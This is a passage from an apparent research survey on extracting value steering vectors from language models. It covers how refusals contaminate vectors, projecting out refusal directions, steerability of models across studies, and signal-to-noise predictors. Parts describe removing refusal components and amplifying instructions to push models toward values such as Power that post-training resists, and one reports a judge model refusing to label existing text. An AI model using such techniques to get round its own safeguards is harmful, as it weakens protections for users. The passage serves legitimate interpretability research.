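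This matters for values because a sincere Power answer can contain harmful content. Advice on dominating a relative should activate the harmfulness direction even if the model gives the advice willingly. That activation arguably belongs in a Power vector, or at least in one for the harsher forms of Power, but the refusal component does not. A researcher cannot easily tell the two apart at the depth where the harmfulness and refusal directions nearly coincide, and value vectors tend to work best in the middle layers, not far from that depth.

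A refusal direction computed by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones mixes refusal with harmful content, because the two sets differ in both. Kwon and colleagues instead compared harmful prompts that the model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. This is better, but the direction probably still includes some difference in severity, since a model is likely to answer the milder requests and refuse the more serious ones.

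### Overlap between persona and refusal directions

Overlap between a persona vector and a refusal direction does not necessarily indicate contamination, because the two may not be exactly perpendicular to begin with. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* measured one case, a persona vector for "compliant". At layer 20, its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and −0.28 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cosines with a random direction were below 0.045 in absolute value. The study describes the persona and refusal directions as approximately perpendicular, since opposite directions would have a cosine of −1, but more closely related than chance would explain.

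The angles between the refusal and persona vectors are about 100° and 106°, so refusal accounts for only 3 and 8 per cent of the persona vector's squared length. But a random direction is a weak baseline for this overlap, because activations vary unevenly across directions and any two extracted vectors might overlap more than random ones would. The cosines between refusal and a range of unrelated traits would be a better baseline.

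The negative sign makes sense because a compliant persona by definition refuses less. The overlap could therefore be part of what "compliant" means, or it could be contamination, if the model refused more often under the instructions for the opposite trait. If r is perpendicular to v and three times as long, the mixing formula would give a cosine of −0.18 with refusals in 6 per cent of the negative set, and −0.28 with refusals in 10 per cent. A cosine of this size is therefore consistent with either explanation.

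The study takes activations from the last token of the prompt, but refusals could still contaminate them. Arditi and others found the refusal direction at the tokens just before the response, so if a model is about to refuse, its activations there may already reflect that.

### Checking a vector for refusal

The simplest check is to count refusals on each side, before and after filtering. The counts give p and q, which indicate roughly how far the vector may have turned. The counts should include answers that open with a disclaimer or break off into a refusal, ideally with the share of tokens affected. It also helps to sort refusals by the reason the model gives, because different kinds do not cancel and can turn the vector even when both sides have equal refusal rates.

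The cosine between the extracted vector and a refusal direction measures the overlap more directly. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) defines the refusal direction as the mean activation over cases the model refused minus the mean over cases it did not. For models that write out their reasoning before answering, it takes the means over either the tokens at the end of the prompt or the reasoning. A researcher extracting Power can apply the same definition to the refusals that the filter discarded. If the model refused a prompt in some samples and answered it in others, comparing those samples holds the question and instruction constant. The resulting direction also reflects the kinds of refusal that occurred in that extraction, unlike one taken from a collection of harmful requests.

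The cosine needs a baseline, such as the vectors for the other nine Schwartz values, extracted in the same way at the same layer. If Power has a cosine of 0.35 with refusal and the others are all between −0.1 and 0.1, the overlap needs explaining. If all ten are near 0.35, the cause is more likely to be the method or the layer. A low cosine does not rule out an effect of refusals, because the model may have refused in a way that the chosen direction does not capture, as in the instructed refusals of Wang and colleagues.

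Scores for individual texts need a baseline too. Kwon and colleagues computed the cosine between their refusal direction and each prompt's activations, and treated a positive value as a sign that the model was inclined to refuse. At a single layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nearly every prompt had a positive cosine, and only 39 per cent of the flagged prompts were harmful. When they averaged over all layers, 99 per cent of the flagged prompts were harmful. The sign of a score at one layer may therefore mean little, and comparing the score with those of ordinary texts is more informative.

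A researcher can also project a large and varied set of texts onto the extracted vector and read those with the highest scores. For a good Power vector, the top texts should be about status, control and ambition. Apologies, safety warnings and statements that the model is only an AI would point to contamination. The set should include refusals of requests that have nothing to do with Power, such as a request for private medical records. These refusals should score low on a good Power vector, but on the vector from the example with 25 per cent refusals they would score three times as high as real Power answers. Reading can also reveal types of refusal that no one thought to build a direction for, but it takes time and relies on the reader's judgement about borderline texts.

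The researcher should record refusals of harmless questions at each steering strength, separately from the value score. If refusals increase while the value score falls, the vector may partly encode refusal. If neither changes, refusal probably doesn't explain why steering had no effect on the value score.

### Subtracting the refusal component

If the contaminated answers are still available, the best correction is to remove the outright refusals and recompute the mean. Under the formula, this recovers v, apart from random error and any bias in which answers remain. Subtraction is more useful when refusal is mixed into accepted answers, or when a researcher has only the finished vector.

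To subtract the refusal component from an estimate e, we compute

corrected = e − ((e·r)/(r·r)) r

Subtracting (e·r / r·r) r from the extracted vector e removes the part of e that lies along the refusal vector r, so the result is perpendicular to r. For example, suppose the value vector v is (1, 0), r is (0, 3), and 25 per cent of the responses are refusals. Then e = 0.75v + 0.25r = (0.75, 0.75). Since e·r = 2.25 and r·r = 9, the formula subtracts a quarter of r, leaving (0.75, 0). This vector is shorter than v but points in the same direction.

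Kwon and colleagues applied this correction to a vector for constructive explanation. To extract it, they instructed the model to refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, with an explanation and an alternative or with a bare sentence, and took the difference. Since both sets consisted of refusals, they expected some refusal to remain in the result and subtracted its projection onto their refusal vector. The combined method raised the share of responses offering a safe alternative from 22 to 61 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their tests of the method's components switched whole vectors on and off without isolating the subtraction, so it is unclear whether that step helped.

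The subtraction is exact only if the value is unrelated to refusal. If the true value vector has a cosine of 0.5 with r, and r is still three times as long, the subtraction also removes part of the value.

| Refusals in the positive set | Error if unrelated: before → after correction | Error if cosine is 0.5: before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18° → 0° | 14° → 30° |
| 25% | 45° → 0° | 30° → 30° |
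| 50% | 72° → 0° | 46° → 30° |

For a related value, the correction leaves an error of 30° however few refusals there were. It more than doubles the error when 10 per cent of the answers are refusals, makes no difference at 25 per cent, and reduces it at 50 per cent. Applying the correction routinely therefore does the most harm when a researcher has already filtered the answers well.

Some of Schwartz's values are probably related to refusal. A model that declines a harmful request is arguably showing the restraint that defines Conformity, so removing refusal from a Conformity vector might leave little more than politeness. An overlap with Stimulation would look more like contamination, because there is less reason to expect a link. Power is a harder case because its more extreme expressions may include harmful content, even though refusing is not part of valuing power. Removing a refusal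 direction built from harmful and harmless prompts would also remove some of that content. Building the direction from refused and answered prompts of similar severity should reduce this loss.

Subtracting only a single direction r creates the opposite problem, because it leaves other kinds of refusal in place. Subtracting several directions would remove more of them, but with a greater risk of removing part of the value too. Wang and colleagues found that removing three or five directions for general refusal from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct made its text less coherent, so those directions evidently encoded more than refusal.

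Anderson and colleagues tested a correction that requires no refusal direction. They replaced the ordinary mean with a robust mean, designed by Lee and Valiant, that gives less weight to activations far from the centre of the data. This removed most of the effect of the corrupted pairs and made almost no difference when the data were clean. But when the injected behaviour was closely related to the intended one, the method sometimes treated the good data as outliers and made the vector worse. The same could happen if most of the positive set were refusals, since the centre of the data would then lie among them. Several other robust methods had almost no effect.

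To test whether an overlap is contamination, a researcher can compute the vector with 20, 10, 5 and 0 per cent refusals in the positive set, keeping the accepted answers the same, and plot its cosine with the refusal direction. If the cosine falls to the level of the other values when there are no refusals, outright refusals caused the overlap, and removing them is enough. If a large overlap remains, it comes from hedges and disclaimers in the accepted answers or from the value itself. Leaving the disclaimers out of the averages would help to tell these two causes apart.

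The researcher can also test the correction by steering with the original and corrected vectors on the same harmless questions. The vectors should first be scaled to equal length, since the subtraction shortens the vector. If the corrected vector produces fewer refusals and at least as much of the value, the subtraction probably removed contamination. If refusals stay the same and the value becomes weaker or blander, the subtraction probably removed part of the value.

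## Which models and which values resist, and what this leaves out of study

The number of refusals in an extraction depends on the model and the value, and prompt steerability gives an early indication of it. The positive set will have too few examples if prompts do not move the model towards the value, and the negative set will have too few if they do not move it away.

### Thirty-two values in ten models

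*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest measurements, from tests of ten models on 32 values. Twelve come from Schwartz (his original ten, plus Humility and Face from the refined theory). Six come from moral foundations theory, which covers concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, and seven from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties. The other seven are kinds of human rights.

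The prompt described the model as a person who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects something, and then gave one of 500 questions, such as whether to give charity the money the person had been saving for a luxury. In another version, the prompt contained three short texts that the user had supposedly written or agreed with, and the model had to infer the user's values from them.

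The judge model, Gemma-3-27B, ranked each answer among five reference texts with known positions on a scale from −10 to 10. It did this three times, and Kim and colleagues computed the score that best fitted the rankings. Steerability is then

gain = score with the instruction − score without it

A model that scores 5 on Benevolence by default and 4 when instructed to reject it has a gain of −1. The ten models fell into three groups.

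| Group | Models | Response to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly steerable | Phi-4, Claude-4-Sonnet | Little movement, especially downwards |
| Moderately steerable | Qwen3-32B, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-3.1-Small | Clear rises, moderate falls |
| Strongly steerable | Grok-4, Gemma-3-27B, Gemini-2.5-Flash, GLM-4-32B | Large movement both ways |

In Phi-4 and Claude-4, Benevolence and Universalism stayed close to their default scores even when the models were told to reject these values strongly. The strongly steerable models lowered both scores substantially. With prompts made of user texts, the order of the models stayed the same, but the largest shifts were smaller.

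Phi-4 and Claude-4 resist in different ways. When told to reject the well-being of people close to them and given the charity question, Claude-4 declined the role, while Phi-4 hedged by recommending that the money be divided between the charity and the luxury. Over all the questions on Benevolence and Universalism, Claude-4 refused much more often than Phi-4, whose refusal rate was among the lowest. Phi-4's negative set for Benevolence would still consist largely of compromises, which a researcher who counted only refusals would miss.

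The gain does not separate these cases, because the judge ranks whatever the model writes, including refusals. In refusing a role, Claude-4 wrote that playing it could normalise harmful attitudes towards loved ones. That answer reads as support for Benevolence, so its score would probably be near the model's default and its gain near zero. Recomputing the gain without the refusals would show how much of the resistance they account for.

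Some low gains may also come from questions that are poorly matched to the value. Given the same instruction, Qwen3-32B donated the money on the grounds that this would hurt the people close to it. The answer follows the instruction, though donating looks generous. Schwartz's Benevolence concerns people one knows, so a question about giving to strangers is a poor test of it. Still, Kim and colleagues found similar gains on questions closely related to a value and on unrelated ones, so poorly matched questions are unlikely to explain the three groups.

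### Values that rise but will not fall

How far a value's score moved depended as much on the direction of the instruction as on the value. Scores for Hedonism and most of the rights rose when models were told to value them but were hard to lower. Conformity hardly moved either way. Many of Schwartz's values and Ross's duties moved in both directions, although a value with a high default score, such as Security, had little room to rise. Models refused fairly rarely when told to value something and most often when told to reject it strongly.

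This asymmetry is partly due to which values were on the list. Developers want models to support care, justice, gratitude and civil rights, so instructing a model to reject them amounts to requesting a value that developers disapprove of. If the list had included cruelty or deceit, models would presumably have refused instructions to value them.

Resistance also depended on how the prompt described the value. On one set of questions, an instruction to reject Conformity gave an average score of 4.7, and an instruction to value it gave 7.1. Kim and colleagues then named two components of Conformity instead, following rules and not upsetting other people. Rejecting both components gave −1.7 and valuing both gave 7.5, which widened the gap between the two conditions from 2.4 to 9.2 points. The same approach made Humility harder to lower. Rejecting its components gave a score of 4.0, compared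 with 2.5 for the direct instruction. Naming the components is worth trying when a negative set is too small, but the resulting vector represents those components, which may not cover the whole value.

A model that responds to prompts about values cannot always be steered through its activations. Kim and colleagues also extracted persona vectors for Schwartz's values in Qwen3-32B and added them at strengths from −10 to 10. Some values shifted, but overall control was limited, even though the model responded moderately well to instructions. They tried this on only one of the ten models, so it is unclear whether the others would show the same gap.

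### Endorsing limits on human rights

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, measured steerability with a more political task. They wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, for example by detaining people without charge after a rise in threats. A judge model, GPT-4.1, scored each response from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). The system prompt assigned the model the role of a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority, and the steerability score was the difference between the average endorsement scores for the two roles.

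A low default endorsement is a poor guide to how firmly a model will keep to it. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B had an average endorsement of 2.27, one of the lowest of the eleven models, but it came close to 5 as a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 reached only 2.4 in the same role. Since no score can be below 1, Claude's steerability score was at most 1.4, compared with an average of 3.10 across models in English.

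These two models were also at opposite ends in *VALUEFLOW*. The judge there was Gemma-3-27B, one of the ten models under test, and it might have scored its own answers too highly. GPT-4.1 would not have this bias towards Gemma, so the agreement between the two results makes self-preference an unlikely explanation for Gemma's high steerability. Size doesn't seem to explain it either, since the 4, 12 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 3 were all highly steerable. Differences in post-training are a more likely cause, although neither study tests this.

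Steerability also varied by language. Samway and colleagues compared English, Romanian and Chinese and found that models were on average most steerable in English, though Claude Sonnet 4 was least steerable there. They suggest that its safety training, which they take to be most extensive in English, may carry over incompletely to other languages. If so, a pass rate measured in English would not predict the size or content of a positive set in Chinese, and vectors from the two languages could differ for reasons unrelated to how the model represents the value.

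Judges can refuse as well. Samway and colleagues first tried Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and it refused to classify more than half of the responses, even though it only had to label existing text. A judge's refusals can therefore remove answers even when the model under study did not refuse.

### Resistance without anything to refuse

Instructions can also fail when the role is harmless. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) told five open-weight models (anyone can download their weights) to act as a student who is bad at maths. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91 per cent of a set of school problems, compared with 92.5 per cent as a good student. The instruction had more effect on Llama-3.1-8B, which fell from 83.5 to 43 per cent, and on Olmo-3.1-32B, which fell from 89 to 19 per cent. Dong and colleagues attribute the failures to post-training, which rewards a knowledgeable,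 helpful assistant and makes it hard for an instruction to produce anything else.

They then amplified the instruction by comparing, at each token, the model's next-word scores under the student prompt with those under an ordinary assistant prompt, and exaggerating the difference. Qwen-2.5-14B's accuracy as a weak student dropped to 11 per cent. Its accuracy as a good student also fell, to 75.5 per cent, so some of the drop may be general damage. But most of it was specific to the weak student, which suggests that before amplification the instruction had affected the model's predictions, but too weakly to change its answers.

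How well a model can be steered also depends on how much instruction it gets. On a test of 32 dimensions of personality, politics, ethics and attitudes to risk, five models had steerability scores between 0.60 and 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt contained one statement about the persona. With five statements, they scored between 0.85 and 0.93. Much of the difference between models disappeared, so a ranking based on one short instruction may mainly show which models need more detail.

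### Twenty successes out of twenty

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict all this evidence of resistance. The researchers gave models dilemmas between opposing Schwartz values. In one, which sets Power against Universalism, a country plans a project that would secure its regional dominance but devastate ecosystems downstream. GPT-4o judged how strongly each answer reflected each value.

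GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were given an additional instruction to act as someone governed entirely by one supreme principle, which was the named target value. The target value then ranked first among the ten in all 20 combinations of model and value. By default, Power had ranked ninth and Hedonism last in GPT-5.2, and the reverse in Qwen3-Max. Security had already ranked first in GPT-5.2 and Universalism in Qwen3-Max, so the instruction changed the top value in the other 18 combinations.

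They also tested ten models with a persona that argued for the target value, a persona that argued for the opposing value, and a neutral prompt. The scores came out in the expected order for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, including all ten values in Claude 4.5 Sonnet. That model's compliance needs explaining, because it belongs to the same family as Claude Sonnet 4.

Differences between the models may explain this. No model in this study appears in either of the other two, and the models here are mostly newer. Four model families had both an older and a newer version. In three of them, the newer version had the expected order for only one or two more values than the older one, and in the fourth it did worse. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max are also related to GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B, respectively, which were moderately steerable in *VALUEFLOW*. The supreme-principle test included no close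 relatives of the models that had resisted most.

The tasks differ more clearly. The supreme-principle instruction only raised values, and most values in *VALUEFLOW* also rose on request. The personas did lower values, but they gave the model something else to defend. A national strategist who supports the project expresses little Universalism but has a recognisable job and an argument to make. A chat model is more likely to treat a person who simply "strongly rejects" the welfare of others as malicious, because that role has neither. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the defender of government authority in the human-rights study also had a public purpose, and Claude Sonnet 4 still would not endorse the restrictions.

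Scoring also accounts for some of the gap. A rank shows only which value came out highest. Suppose Power starts 1.5 points below a model's average and the highest value is 1 point above it. Power will rank first whether it gains 2.6 points, ending 1.1 above the average, or 4.5 points, ending 3 above. The persona test has a similar weakness, since a tiny rise and a tiny fall would pass it, but in practice the two personas' scores differed by an average of 2.46 points on a six-point scale, ranging from 1.58 for Security to 3.20 for Power.

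Asking models to rank texts instead of rating them can change the result, even when the texts are identical. When Kim and colleagues had several models rate the same texts from −10 to 10, the models disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value in 48 per cent of cases. Ranking the texts reduced this to 29 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used direct ratings from a single judge, GPT-4o, though they checked them against three people and found that GPT-4o agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other.

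Their remaining experiment reduces the contradiction, because its results are much closer to the resistance that Kim and colleagues found. They asked the models to affirm or criticise each value, and scored the answers from −2 (criticism) to 2 (endorsement). Universalism averaged 0.79 and Self-Direction 0.57 even when the prompt invited criticism, while Power and Conformity stayed slightly below zero even when it invited praise. Models that readily argued for Power in a dilemma would not endorse it as a principle.

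The difference in tasks therefore seems to explain most of the disagreement. The scoring seems to explain some of it, and newer models may also contribute. Running both kinds of instruction on the same models and scoring every answer with both methods would show how much each factor contributes. Either way, the distinction between acting on a value and endorsing it matters for extraction. An answer can recommend the dam for the sake of regional dominance while criticising dominance. That answer would go into the positive set for Power if the judge scored behaviour, but not if it scored approval of the value.

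### A map of 53 traits

Prompt tests do not show whether extraction succeeds. A map of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, published by Zeng and colleagues in July 2026, gives more direct evidence because they extracted a vector for each trait and steered with it. They scored how strongly the model showed the trait without steering (the baseline) on a scale from 0 to 100, then measured how many points the score rose at the highest steering strength, averaged over the layers they tried (the gain).

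| Label | Baseline | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 70 or more | 10 or less |
| Steerable | Below 70 | 10 or more, with a rising trend in at least one layer |
| Intractable | Below 70 | 10 or less, or no usable vector |

The traits cover four domains. "Clinician" traits are ways of talking to patients, such as showing empathy or tending to over-diagnose, and "agentic" traits are ways of carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful. "Generic" traits include sycophancy, sarcasm and the five main dimensions of personality. The counts below are for natural, steerable and intractable traits, in that order.

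| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6, 10, 1 | 6, 10, 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 3, 16, 0 | 7, 7, 4 |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6, 2, 0 | 7, 1, 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9, 0, 0 | 9, 0, 0 |
| Total | 53 | 24, 28, 1 | 29, 18, 5 |

The models differed most on the generic traits, where Qwen3-8B was steerable on 16 of 19 and gpt-oss-20b on only seven. (The total for gpt-oss-20b is 52 because the table omits "evil", for which the model would not write positive examples.) Exaggeration was the most steerable trait in both models, and the other traits with large gains were mostly showy or undesirable, such as sycophancy. The models usually showed competence and care for the user already, and steering added little.

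A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which clinician traits are desirable, and the judgments agreed with the map on 16 of 17 traits. All six natural traits were among the seven that the psychologist considered desirable. The exception was the seventh, an exploratory style of questioning, which the psychologist approved of only in moderation and which was not natural in either model. Six traits drawn at random from the 17 would all be desirable about once in 1,800 draws. That figure overstates the evidence somewhat, because traits such as empathy and emotional containment overlap, and another psychologist might have drawn the line elsewhere. But the result supports the idea that a model's defaults follow what its developers wanted.

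The evidence about the undesirable traits is weaker. Zeng and colleagues describe all ten as steerable, along with the exploratory style, which would make eleven. Yet they count only ten steerable traits in each model, plus one intractable trait that differs between the models. At least one undesirable trait must therefore have been intractable in one of the models. The 16 matches are between "desirable" and "natural", and do not show that every undesirable trait can be steered.

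The most serious problem with the map is that the "intractable" label covers three kinds of trait that call for different remedies: those the model refuses to exemplify, those whose extracted vector has no effect, and those that may not show up in a single reply. Zeng and colleagues report six intractable results out of 106 combinations of model and trait, but these six do not include the clearest case of refusal, "evil" in gpt-oss-20b.

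Averaging over layers can also hide a good vector. If a vector raises the score by 40 points at one of five layers and has no effect at the others, its average gain is 8 points. With a low baseline, that trait would count as intractable under the stated thresholds, even though steering worked well at one layer. Also reporting the result for the best layer would avoid this.

The label "natural" also has problems. Steering towards humour in gpt-oss-20b lowered the humour score by 27 points, which suggests a bad vector or damaged text, but the trait counts as natural because its baseline was high. Zeng and colleagues did not steer systematically in the negative direction, so the label does not show whether steering can reduce a natural trait. Some traits fit none of the definitions. Optimism in gpt-oss-20b had a baseline of 76.0, too high for "steerable", and a gain of 10.3, too high for "natural".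 Zeng and colleagues treat it as steerable.

The labels are fairly stable under other thresholds. Moving the baseline threshold to 65 or 75 changed none of them, and moving the gain threshold to 5 or 15 changed at most ten per model. But gpt-oss-20b was the judge throughout, including for its own answers. Zeng and colleagues compared its scores with those of GPT-4.1-mini on three traits and found similar patterns, but a third model wrote the answers being scored, so the comparison cannot show whether gpt-oss-20b favours its own writing. With only two models, which differ in family, size and post-training, we also cannot tell what made gpt-oss-20b less steerable on the generic traits.

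### Missing examples

These results suggest that researchers lack positive examples of values that developers disapprove of, because the model refuses or hedges, and negative examples of values that developers approve of. For example, the agentic trait "ethical" is natural in both models that Zeng and colleagues studied, so a vector for it requires answers that bend rules or ignore harm, which a chat model is trained not to give.

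Han and colleagues sorted a model's ordinary answers, which avoids asking for negative answers but does not remove the shortage of them. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's answers express Benevolence to some degree. Han and colleagues' 26,334 questions would still yield about 1,300 negative answers, which is plenty, but many of them might be about code or arithmetic, where nobody's welfare is at stake. The positive and negative sets would then differ in topic, and the vector would partly separate personal advice from programming.

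The easiest traits to study lie between these extremes. A chat model will exaggerate or be plain on request, so a researcher can fill both sets. Success with such traits is good evidence that the method works, but weak evidence that it would work for Power or cruelty.

The choice of models is similarly biased. Extracting a vector requires access to the residual stream, but outside researchers can only prompt closed models such as Claude or GPT-5.2. Even Dong and colleagues' method, which needs only the next-token scores, was limited to open-weight models for this reason. When a closed model resists a Power instruction, an outsider cannot tell whether it represents Power poorly or represents it clearly and declines to express it, although the company that built the model could check.

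Open-weight models vary in how permissive they are. Of the six in *VALUEFLOW*, one was weakly steerable, three moderately and two strongly, much like the four closed models. The bias towards permissive models arises when researchers choose among the open ones. Refusals leave gaps in the table of vectors, so a researcher with limited computing time has good reason to prefer a model that fills both sets. Many extraction studies use small Qwen and Llama chat models, which generally cooperate. How much this choice affects published results is unknown.

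### Which conclusions become weaker

If a study finds that vectors for Benevolence steer better than vectors for Power, the difference could come from the number and quality of the answers used to extract them, rather than from language models representing kindness more clearly than ambition. To rule this out, the researcher would have to match the Benevolence sets to the Power sets in size, refusal rate and range of questions, and compare the vectors again.

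Claims about how values relate to one another are at risk too. Schwartz places Power opposite Benevolence, and it would be striking if their vectors pointed in opposite directions in a language model. But refusals alone could produce some of that opposition. Suppose that the true vectors for Power and Benevolence are perpendicular and of length 1, and that the shift towards refusal is perpendicular to both and three times as long. If a quarter of the positive set for Power and a quarter of the negative set for Benevolence are refusals, then

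Power estimate = 0.75 × Power + 0.25 × refusal

Benevolence estimate = Benevolence − 0.25 × refusal

The cosine between these estimates is −0.42, although the true vectors have a cosine of 0. A researcher testing Schwartz's circle should therefore check whether the opposition between vectors remains when refusals are removed from the sets.

General statements about "the values of language models" are weaker when they depend on what a few cooperative models say on request. A low score after an instruction may reflect the role, wording or language of the prompt, and a high score may show only that the model can argue for a position. Findings about default values, such as the high priority that most models give to Benevolence, are more reliable because measuring a default does not require the model to act against it. However, these findings describe only what the model usually expresses, not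 what else it represents.

Researchers could reduce the bias with little extra work by listing the value and model as a failed extraction, instead of dropping them, when a positive or negative set is too small. Readers could then see whether the missing results are spread evenly or concentrated in the values that models are trained to avoid.

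## Why adding a vector can fail to move a model

Adding an extracted vector to a model may change its behaviour very little, as Kim and colleagues found for some values in Qwen3-32B. There are four likely causes. The vector may point in the wrong direction, the model may have no single direction for the value, the model may already express the value as strongly as the test can measure, or it may return to its usual behaviour partway through an answer. Extracting the vector from cleaner or more numerous answers would help only if the vector points in the wrong direction, so researchers would benefit from finding the cause before collecting more.

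### The slope and the choice of strength

The usual measure of steerability is still the one Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024, the slope of the model's preference for a behaviour plotted against steering strength. The preference is the model's raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its raw score for the other answer. If the preference rises steadily from −3 at a strength of −1.5 to 3 at a strength of 1.5, the slope is 2.

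A straight line suits this test because the strengths are small and the difference in scores has no upper limit. It is less suitable when a judge scores written answers over a wide range of strengths. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tried strengths from 1 to 20 and found that trait scores typically rose at first, peaked at a low or moderate strength and then fell, while coherence declined throughout. Suppose a vector produces Power scores of 20, 45, 60, 40 and 10 at strengths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The fitted slope is −2.5, which suggests that the vector is reversed, even though it tripled the score at a strength of 2.

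The strength can also be too low. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a particular task. Such a vector had almost no effect when it was scaled to the size of the change that occurs naturally in the model's activations. It changed the answers in both models at the much larger size that is conventional in steering. Llama did not respond to equally large vectors in other directions, so size alone was not enough. Before calling a value unsteerable, a researcher should plot the vector's effect and the text quality across the full range of strengths, and compare the vector with others of the same size.

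### A badly estimated vector

Tan and colleagues tested 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or opinions, on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Many behaviours barely changed when their vectors were added. For several, the vector moved the model's answers to almost half of the test questions in the wrong direction. Averaging the slopes across questions hides this, because the average is zero both when no answers move and when half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half −2.

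Some of the vectors encoded incidental features of the test, such as the answer labels. A vector often worked better when the answer showing the behaviour had one label than when it had the other, even though the researchers had balanced the data so that this answer was equally often "A" and "B", or "Yes" and "No". Vectors also tended to work less well when the test prompt contained an instruction that was absent during extraction. This matters for values because a researcher may extract a vector from a model under a Power instruction and then test it without one.

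The behaviours that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. This could mean that some datasets contain poor examples, or that both models lack a clean representation of the same behaviours. The correlation is consistent with either explanation. Refusals cannot explain the weak steerability here, because the models only read answers that were already filled in.

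Good answers can still produce a bad vector if the researcher averages the wrong tokens. Han and colleagues compared vectors from whole answers with vectors from five tokens of each answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the whole-answer vectors from uninstructed responses raised value scores by an average of 1.42 points on a six-point scale, while vectors from the middle five tokens lowered them by 1.41. All the vectors had the same steering strength, which may have been too high for some, so the lower scores could reflect damaged answers as well as a wrong direction.

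Later studies looked for properties of the extraction data that predict steerability. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2 7B Chat. They subtracted the negative activation from the positive one for each pair of answers, then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average difference, which is the steering vector. Steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way on datasets where these similarities were high. It also worked better when the positive and negative activations overlapped less along the vector. Steering moved about a third of all test questions the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets.

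Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found a slightly better predictor, the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

Here μ is the extracted vector and ‖μ‖² is its squared length. Tr Σ⁺ and Tr Σ⁻ are the variances of the positive and negative activations, each summed over all dimensions. The ratio is high when the two sets of activations are far apart compared with the spread within each set.

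They computed the ratio on half of each dataset and steerability on the other half. Across six models and 38 datasets, the correlation between the two was 0.76, so the ratio accounts for somewhat more than half of the variation in steerability. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets. Most of the remaining variation is between layers, which suggests that the ratio could help a researcher choose a layer without generating steered answers.

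Vector length may account for some of the correlation between the ratio and steerability. A longer vector gives the ratio a larger numerator, and it also pushes the model further at the same strength, which makes the slope steeper. But on the personality datasets, the full ratio predicted steerability better than its numerator alone in five of the six models. The average cosine that Braun and colleagues used, which doesn't depend on length, also had correlations of 0.63 to 0.82 with steerability. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result. All the tests were multiple-choice, so the ratio may predict steerability less well when a model writes free text.

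To learn why the ratio predicts steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the extracted vector and the true one, and a much weaker correlation, −0.33, with the number of other active features. A high ratio therefore seems to mean that the extraction recovered the intended direction, provided the real data resemble the artificial data.

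### When a high ratio means refusal

Refusals break that resemblance. In the artificial data, only the intended feature differed on average between the positive and negative sets, and every other feature varied in the same way in both. When a model refuses mainly on the positive side, the sets also differ in how often it refuses, and the ratio does not separate that difference from the intended one.

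The earlier example of mixing refusals into a Power vector makes this concrete. The true Power shift has a length of 1, and the refusal shift is perpendicular to it and three times as long. Suppose that the activations of real Power answers, refusals and negative answers each have a total variance of 2. If a share p of the positive set are refusals, the squared length of the extracted vector is (1 − p)² + 9p². Mixing two kinds of answer also adds 10p(1 − p) to the variance of the positive set, because the squared distance between their means is 1 + 9 = 10. The ratio is therefore

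SNR = ((1 − p)² + 9p²) / (4 + 10p(1 − p))

The last column below gives the average cosine between the individual differences and the vector, assuming that the scatter spreads over many dimensions.

| Refusals in the positive set | Angle from the true Power vector | Signal-to-noise ratio | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0° | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 25% | 45° | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| 50% | 72° | 0.38 | 0.47 |
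| 100% | 90° | 2.25 | 0.83 |

When refusals make up 25 per cent of the positive set, both measures fall a little, which looks like ordinary noise even though the vector has turned by 45°. At 50 per cent, both are higher than for the clean set. A positive set made up entirely of refusals has a signal-to-noise ratio nine times as high as a set of real Power answers, but its vector contains no Power. A researcher who chose prompts by this ratio could end up with the ones the model refuses most.

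The ratio is still useful after the researcher removes the refusals. Plotting how far each positive answer lies along the vector also helps. If 25 per cent of these answers were refusals, the example would produce two separate clusters, because the refusals score three times as high as the real Power answers. If all of them were refusals, there would be only one cluster, and the researcher would have to read the answers to learn what it contains.

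### A value without a single direction

Some concepts have no average direction. Language models represent the days of the week as a circle, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. On a perfect circle the seven steps add up to zero, and a difference in means for "one day later" would therefore be zero, however many examples it averaged.

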